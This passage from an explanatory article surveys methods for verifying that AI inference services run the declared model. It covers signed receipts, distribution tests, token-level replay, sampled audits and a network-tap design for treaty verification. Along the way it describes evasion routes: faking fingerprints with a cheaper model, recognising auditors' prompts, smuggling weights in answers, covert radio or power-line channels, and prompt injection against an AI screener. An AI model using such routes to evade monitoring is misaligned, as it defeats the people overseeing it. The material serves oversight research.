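The full format has several more fields, such as a serial number, but a receipt usually takes up less than a kilobyte. The customer's software checks it as follows:

1. It verifies the signature and confirms that the hardware's own signed report contains the matching public key. Otherwise the signature could come from any machine.
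2. It hashes the request it sent and the answer it received, and compares both with the receipt.
3. It compares the model's digest with a reference value.
4. It confirms that the measurements in the receipt equal those in the hardware's report, and that they belong to software the customer accepts.
5. It checks that the nonce is the one it supplied.

The model's digest connects the receipt to the inspector's visit. If the digest is the root hash of the weights from the server's manifest, the customer's software can follow the tree up to R and confirm that both checks refer to the same weights. The draft defines three ways to compute the digest, and a Merkle tree is not one of them. But it allows a receipt to omit the method, and a verifier can still compare the digest with a known value.

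A receipt is only as trustworthy as the software that signs it. Tsyrulnikov states that the two hashes do not prove that the answer is the model's output for that request. A program that forwards requests to another model could sign a valid receipt, so someone must have read the measured code. The hardware's report usually dates from startup, and the GPU again needs separate evidence.

Receipts also cannot show that none are missing. Gaps in the serial numbers may reveal lost receipts, but compromised software can number them arbitrarily, and a provider can run undeclared work without issuing receipts.

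Cyntrisec, the company behind the draft, has demonstrated receipts on three cloud platforms. Its software checks the whole chain from the receipt to the hardware only on Amazon's platform. On the other two, which use Intel's TEE, the receipt refers to the startup report, but the evidence for the signing key is separate. Under the draft, that arrangement does not count as proof that a TEE produced the receipt.

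### Testing the answers without the provider's help

A customer whose provider issues no receipts can still compare its answers with those of a copy of the model she trusts. In model equality testing, she collects many answers from each and asks whether both sets could come from the same distribution. According to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, the test uses a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

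MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the service, k measures how similar two texts are, and E means the average. Suppose the trusted copy answers a one-word prompt with "red" 70% of the time and "blue" 30%, while the service gives each 50% of the time. Let k be 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. Two answers from the trusted copy match 58% of the time, two from the service 50%, and one from each 50%. The result is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08, while identical distributions would give zero. Samples vary by chance, so she can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and see how often the shuffled sets differ by at least as much as the original sets.

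The test doesn't need the provider's cooperation, but it needs the reference weights or a trusted source of answers generated with them. It can't show whether any single answer came from the genuine model. A provider that recognizes the tester's repeated prompts could send only those prompts to the genuine model.

Some cheating does not affect the answers. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) points out that providers charge for the tokens a model uses in hidden reasoning, and that customers cannot detect an inflated count from the output.

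### Fingerprints and replay

A cooperating provider can supply evidence about the calculation behind an answer. TOPLOC, a method described by Rinberg and colleagues, records the largest values in the model's final hidden layer and their positions, and encodes them as a polynomial to save space. A verifier with the same weights runs the request and answer through the model and compares the resulting values with the provider's. Processing the finished text in a single pass typically handles three to ten times as many tokens per second as generating them one by one.

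Rinberg and colleagues object that a matching fingerprint shows only that the text is consistent with a run of the declared model. That model computes final-layer values for any text it processes, so a provider could generate an answer with a cheaper model, pass it once through the declared one and submit genuine fingerprints from that pass.

A related method, DiFR, also checks how the server chose each token. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server picks one using a random number derived from a seed. Suppose the probabilities are 50% for "red", 30% for "blue" and 20% for "green", and the random number is 0.62. "Red" covers 0 to 0.5, "blue" 0.5 to 0.8 and "green" 0.8 to 1, so the server has to pick "blue". A verifier with the same weights and seed also gets "blue". Text from another model would soon include tokens the verifier would not have picked with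 that seed.

Tiny rounding differences between machines can change which token is chosen when the random number falls near a boundary. One version of DiFR allows for this by placing a narrow bell curve around the number and measuring how much of the curve lies in each token's range. If the number is 0.495 and the curve's standard deviation is 0.01, "red" scores 69% and "blue" 31%, so either is plausible, but "green" scores practically zero. The seed has to be fixed in advance because a provider that chose it afterwards could find one that fits a very short answer.

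With 300 tokens of output, DiFR can almost perfectly distinguish a model from a copy whose weights have been compressed to four bits each. If the provider also supplies fingerprints of the model's internal values, two tokens can be enough.

Rinberg and colleagues use the method against an intruder who controls a company's inference server and smuggles out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers. A secure log records every request, answer and seed, and an isolated server replays a random selection. They tested four models on 500 prompts each, with answers of up to 500 tokens. Rounding left more than one token possible at only about 2% of positions. For the largest model, with 30 billion weights, they calculated that an intruder could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity without being detected. Stealing a terabyte of weights would then take more than 200 days instead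 of about one.

The paper gives the false alarm rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, a large difference for a service that answers millions of requests. About 0.1% of honest tokens from the largest model received the worst possible score. At that rate, an honest 500-token answer would have a 39% chance of containing at least one, so one such token is weak evidence. The researchers therefore also consider how highly the model ranked the token.

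Cankaya wants replay to match exactly, which would remove the need for tolerances. This is difficult because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. GPUs change the order of their additions depending partly on how many requests they process together.

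He proposes recording what determines the order: the type of hardware, the exact weights, how the provider divides the model among GPUs, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes while the service is running, so the log needs only one extra number per step. The provider also has to avoid operations whose order depends on which part of the chip finishes first. A verifier can then repeat the arithmetic exactly, even on different hardware.

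Tsyrulnikov considers exact reproduction impractical, as do Guo and colleagues. Cankaya offers evidence against that view with a proof of concept that replays a 4-billion-weight model in one software library, using an emulator he has not optimized for speed. It is therefore still unknown whether exact reproduction works for a large commercial service. If it does, a verifier can compare digests of the original and repeated answers instead of deciding how much difference to tolerate.

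### How many answers to check

Replaying every answer would cost too much, so these methods rely on random samples. Suppose a share p of all answers breaks the rules. One randomly chosen answer is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independently chosen answers are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting P to 95% and solving for p gives

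p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 checks, this is 0.99%. If all 300 are clean, the verifier can be 95% confident that violations make up less than about 1% of the answers. A convenient approximation is 3/n. Cankaya gives these values:

| Clean checks | Violations are below (95% confidence) | Chance of catching a 1% violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 63.4% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 95.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 99.996% |
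| 3,000 | 0.10% | Nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Nearly 100% |

The formula does not depend on the size of the service, so a large data center needs no more checks than a small one to detect the same rate of violations. But the number of violations that can go undetected grows with the service. Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers about 17 billion requests a day, where a 1% violation rate would mean 170 million violations a day. If only 1,000 requests a day broke the rules, 10,000 checks a day would catch one about once every 1,700 days. Sampling therefore suits rules about large-scale use much better than rules against a few especially dangerous requests.

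The formula also assumes that a check always detects a violation. If a check detects one only with probability d, p × d replaces p, and more checks are needed.

### Audits that keep the weights secret

IMMACULATE, built by Guo and colleagues, uses checks with a very low d. It addresses providers that cheat to save money, and it does not show the auditor the weights.

1. The provider publishes a commitment to its full-precision model, in the form of a hash.
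2. With each answer, the server returns a commitment to the scores from which it chose each token. It stores the scores, which take up about 1 kilobyte per token, for a limited time.
3. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. After receiving an answer, the auditor reveals who they are and demands a proof.
4. The provider reruns the request on the committed model and proves how far the stored scores differ from the correct ones.

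The difference is measured as the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. In the earlier example, the distance between a 70/30 split and a 50/50 split is 0.2. The distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps for an unmodified copy of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, 1.7% for a version with less precise arithmetic, and 11% for a substituted model with 8 billion weights. The auditor flags an answer if too many of its steps exceed the limit.

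This caught between 42% and 99% of answers from substituted models, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those produced with less precise arithmetic. Even a low rate can be enough to expose repeated cheating. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and a check catches 1% of those cases, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of at least one detection. To reduce false accusations, the researchers would tolerate up to three flagged answers among the 3,000 checked each day. They calculate that this rule would still catch such a provider on at least 30% of days, so the chance of it going undetected for thirty days is at most about 1 in 44,000.

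The estimated false alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000 answers. This estimate comes from a statistical model of rare events, because the tests covered only a few thousand answers. Storing the scores and returning commitments reduced the service's throughput by no more than 1%. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as answering the request, which matters little if audits are rare.

The 10% assumption is reasonable for a company trying to save money, but a government that wants to misuse a model a few times has no reason to cheat that often. The design also fails if the provider can recognize the auditor. Although the paper describes the method as working without trusted hardware, its prototype produces the proofs inside an Intel TEE. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the TEE, but they would require much more computation.

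These methods ask for different things from the provider and the person checking:

| Method | Provider's cooperation | Who needs the weights | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed receipt | Suitable hardware and signing software | Only the provider; the customer needs their digest | Measured software signed for this request and answer |
| Model equality testing | None | The tester, unless someone she trusts supplies sample answers | The service's answers resemble the model's overall |
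| TOPLOC | Fingerprints | The verifier | The text is consistent with a run of the model |
| DiFR | Seeds and settings, with fingerprints optional | The verifier | The model would have chosen these tokens |
| Bit-exact replay | Batch sizes and a full description of the setup | The machine that does the replay | The model produced exactly this answer |
| IMMACULATE | Commitments, stored scores and proofs | Only the provider | The provider does not cheat on a large share of requests |

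None of them rules out undeclared work on the same machines.

### Verification between rival states

Replay requires the model weights and the customers' conversations, and a government would not hand either to a rival. Cankaya's 2026 architecture is meant to allow replay while keeping both the weights and the conversations in the building. It also covers undeclared work, because it monitors all traffic in and out of each pod of AI processors.

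The verifier installs network taps on the links that connect a pod to the outside. While the service runs:

1. The tap copies everything that crosses the link and hashes it in groups of packets. It does not know where one file ends and the next begins.
2. Only the hashes leave the tap for the verifier. A passive splitter, made of fused glass fibers with no electronics, sends the prover an identical copy.
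3. The prover computes the same hashes from its own recording of the traffic, which would reveal a tap that tried to send out anything else. The prover's equipment also converts the light to an electrical signal and back, to remove information hidden in the light or its timing. The verifier checks that the hashes come through this step unchanged.
4. The prover keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest that says which hashes belong to which requests and answers.

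The verifier can later choose some of the hashes at random and have the prover explain them in an isolated room inside the data center:

1. The challenge enters through a data diode.
2. The prover supplies the matching traffic and the details needed to repeat the computation.
3. At least three separate computer systems receive the same data. The prover trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last, and each is behind its own air gap.
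4. Each system checks the traffic against the hashes, repeats the computation and screens the result for forbidden uses.
5. The systems compare their verdicts. If they agree, a minimal result leaves the room, and both sides see it.

The prover fails outright if it cannot produce data that match a hash. If the replay gives a different answer, or the three systems disagree, the parties have to investigate. A dishonest system could leak information one bit at a time by disagreeing on purpose, so the parties also need to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

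Repeating a model's computation requires powerful processors that are too complex to trust. Cankaya therefore gives each system a small trusted device that sends the inputs to an untrusted processor but withholds the answer the prover claimed, so the processor cannot copy it. The small device only has to compare the processor's answer with the claimed one. Splitting the work this way seems to be the best idea in the architecture, because the small device is simple enough for one side to build and examine thoroughly.

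Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the isolated room. Cankaya cites a system that needs 803 seconds on one GPU to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Three such GPUs could produce about 320 proofs a day, enough for the 1% bound. But the proofs use whole-number arithmetic, so they do not exactly reproduce what a GPU computes.

Cankaya calls the architecture a working draft, published to attract corrections. Parts of it have precedents, but many problems remain open:

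- **Explaining the traffic.** Much of what enters and leaves a pod has nothing to do with requests and answers, and nobody has established how much of it a prover could reproduce exactly. Unexplained traffic could carry hidden results.
- **Building the equipment.** A tap also needs a component that removes hidden signals from ordinary network traffic. Researchers have made one from a programmable switch, but no version with fixed circuits exists. It is also unclear how to install and power the taps securely.
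- **Other ways out.** Data could leave by radio or through the power lines. The draft aims to hold such channels below kilobits per second. One kilobit a second would need about 250 years to carry a terabyte of weights, but it could carry roughly 60 tokens of text a second, enough for a few secret conversations.
- **Leaks from the room.** The isolated room contains the verifier's own programmable computers working on the prover's secrets. Even a few leaked bits could matter there.
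- **Judging the content.** Recognizing a forbidden use takes judgment, and an AI system that does the screening could be misled by instructions hidden in the text.
- **Assigning blame.** A mismatch may come from cheating, a software fault or a flipped bit. Without an agreed way to tell them apart, a cheater can blame a malfunction, or false alarms can wreck the agreement.

Training is harder to cover than answering requests, because the monitored area may have to include the whole cluster, or the taps may have to handle much faster internal links. Work that stays inside a pod also produces no outside traffic while it runs. The draft proposes detecting such work by wiping memory and by comparing the declared work with what the hardware could have done in the same time, but the research on that comparison is not yet published.

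### Where a person's check fits

People cannot compare digests for millions of answers a day, and machines are better at comparing 256-bit values. It is more useful for a person to check the few small devices that do the hashing and comparing. The software or circuit configuration of these devices rarely changes, so a printed reference value stays valid for a long time.

In Cankaya's design, neither side trusts chips from the other, even after inspecting them. Each side would therefore use the digest check on its own equipment, to find out whether anyone has reprogrammed or replaced it since the last visit. The inspector could also test a tap by sending a file of her choice through it and comparing the hash with one she computed on her own device. If she makes up the file that day, the tap cannot have stored its hash in advance. The tap could still produce correct hashes during the test and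 false ones later, so the test supplements the digest check.

A fleet of 200,000 GPUs in pods of 300 would have nearly 670 pods. If each pod had one tap and each check took a minute, reading every code would take about 11 hours. By the sampling formula, if 60 randomly chosen taps all showed correct codes, she could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the taps are altered.

People could also confirm that both sides hold the same record. Each side combines the day's hashes into a root hash and fixes that value. Two officials then agree on a challenge by rolling dice, and each official's own computer shows the first five hexadecimal digits of H(challenge ‖ root). Both write their digits down before either reads them aloud, so neither can copy the other. If the records differ, the digits will match only about once in a million times.

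The reference value for the model needs the most care, because if that value is wrong, every later check will confirm the wrong model. Receipts, replay and IMMACULATE all compare the service with a particular set of weights, but none of them shows that those weights passed a safety evaluation. Somebody has to compare the model's digest with the evaluators' record, using at least 40 hexadecimal digits because the provider prepared the model. Two people can do this in a few minutes for each release.
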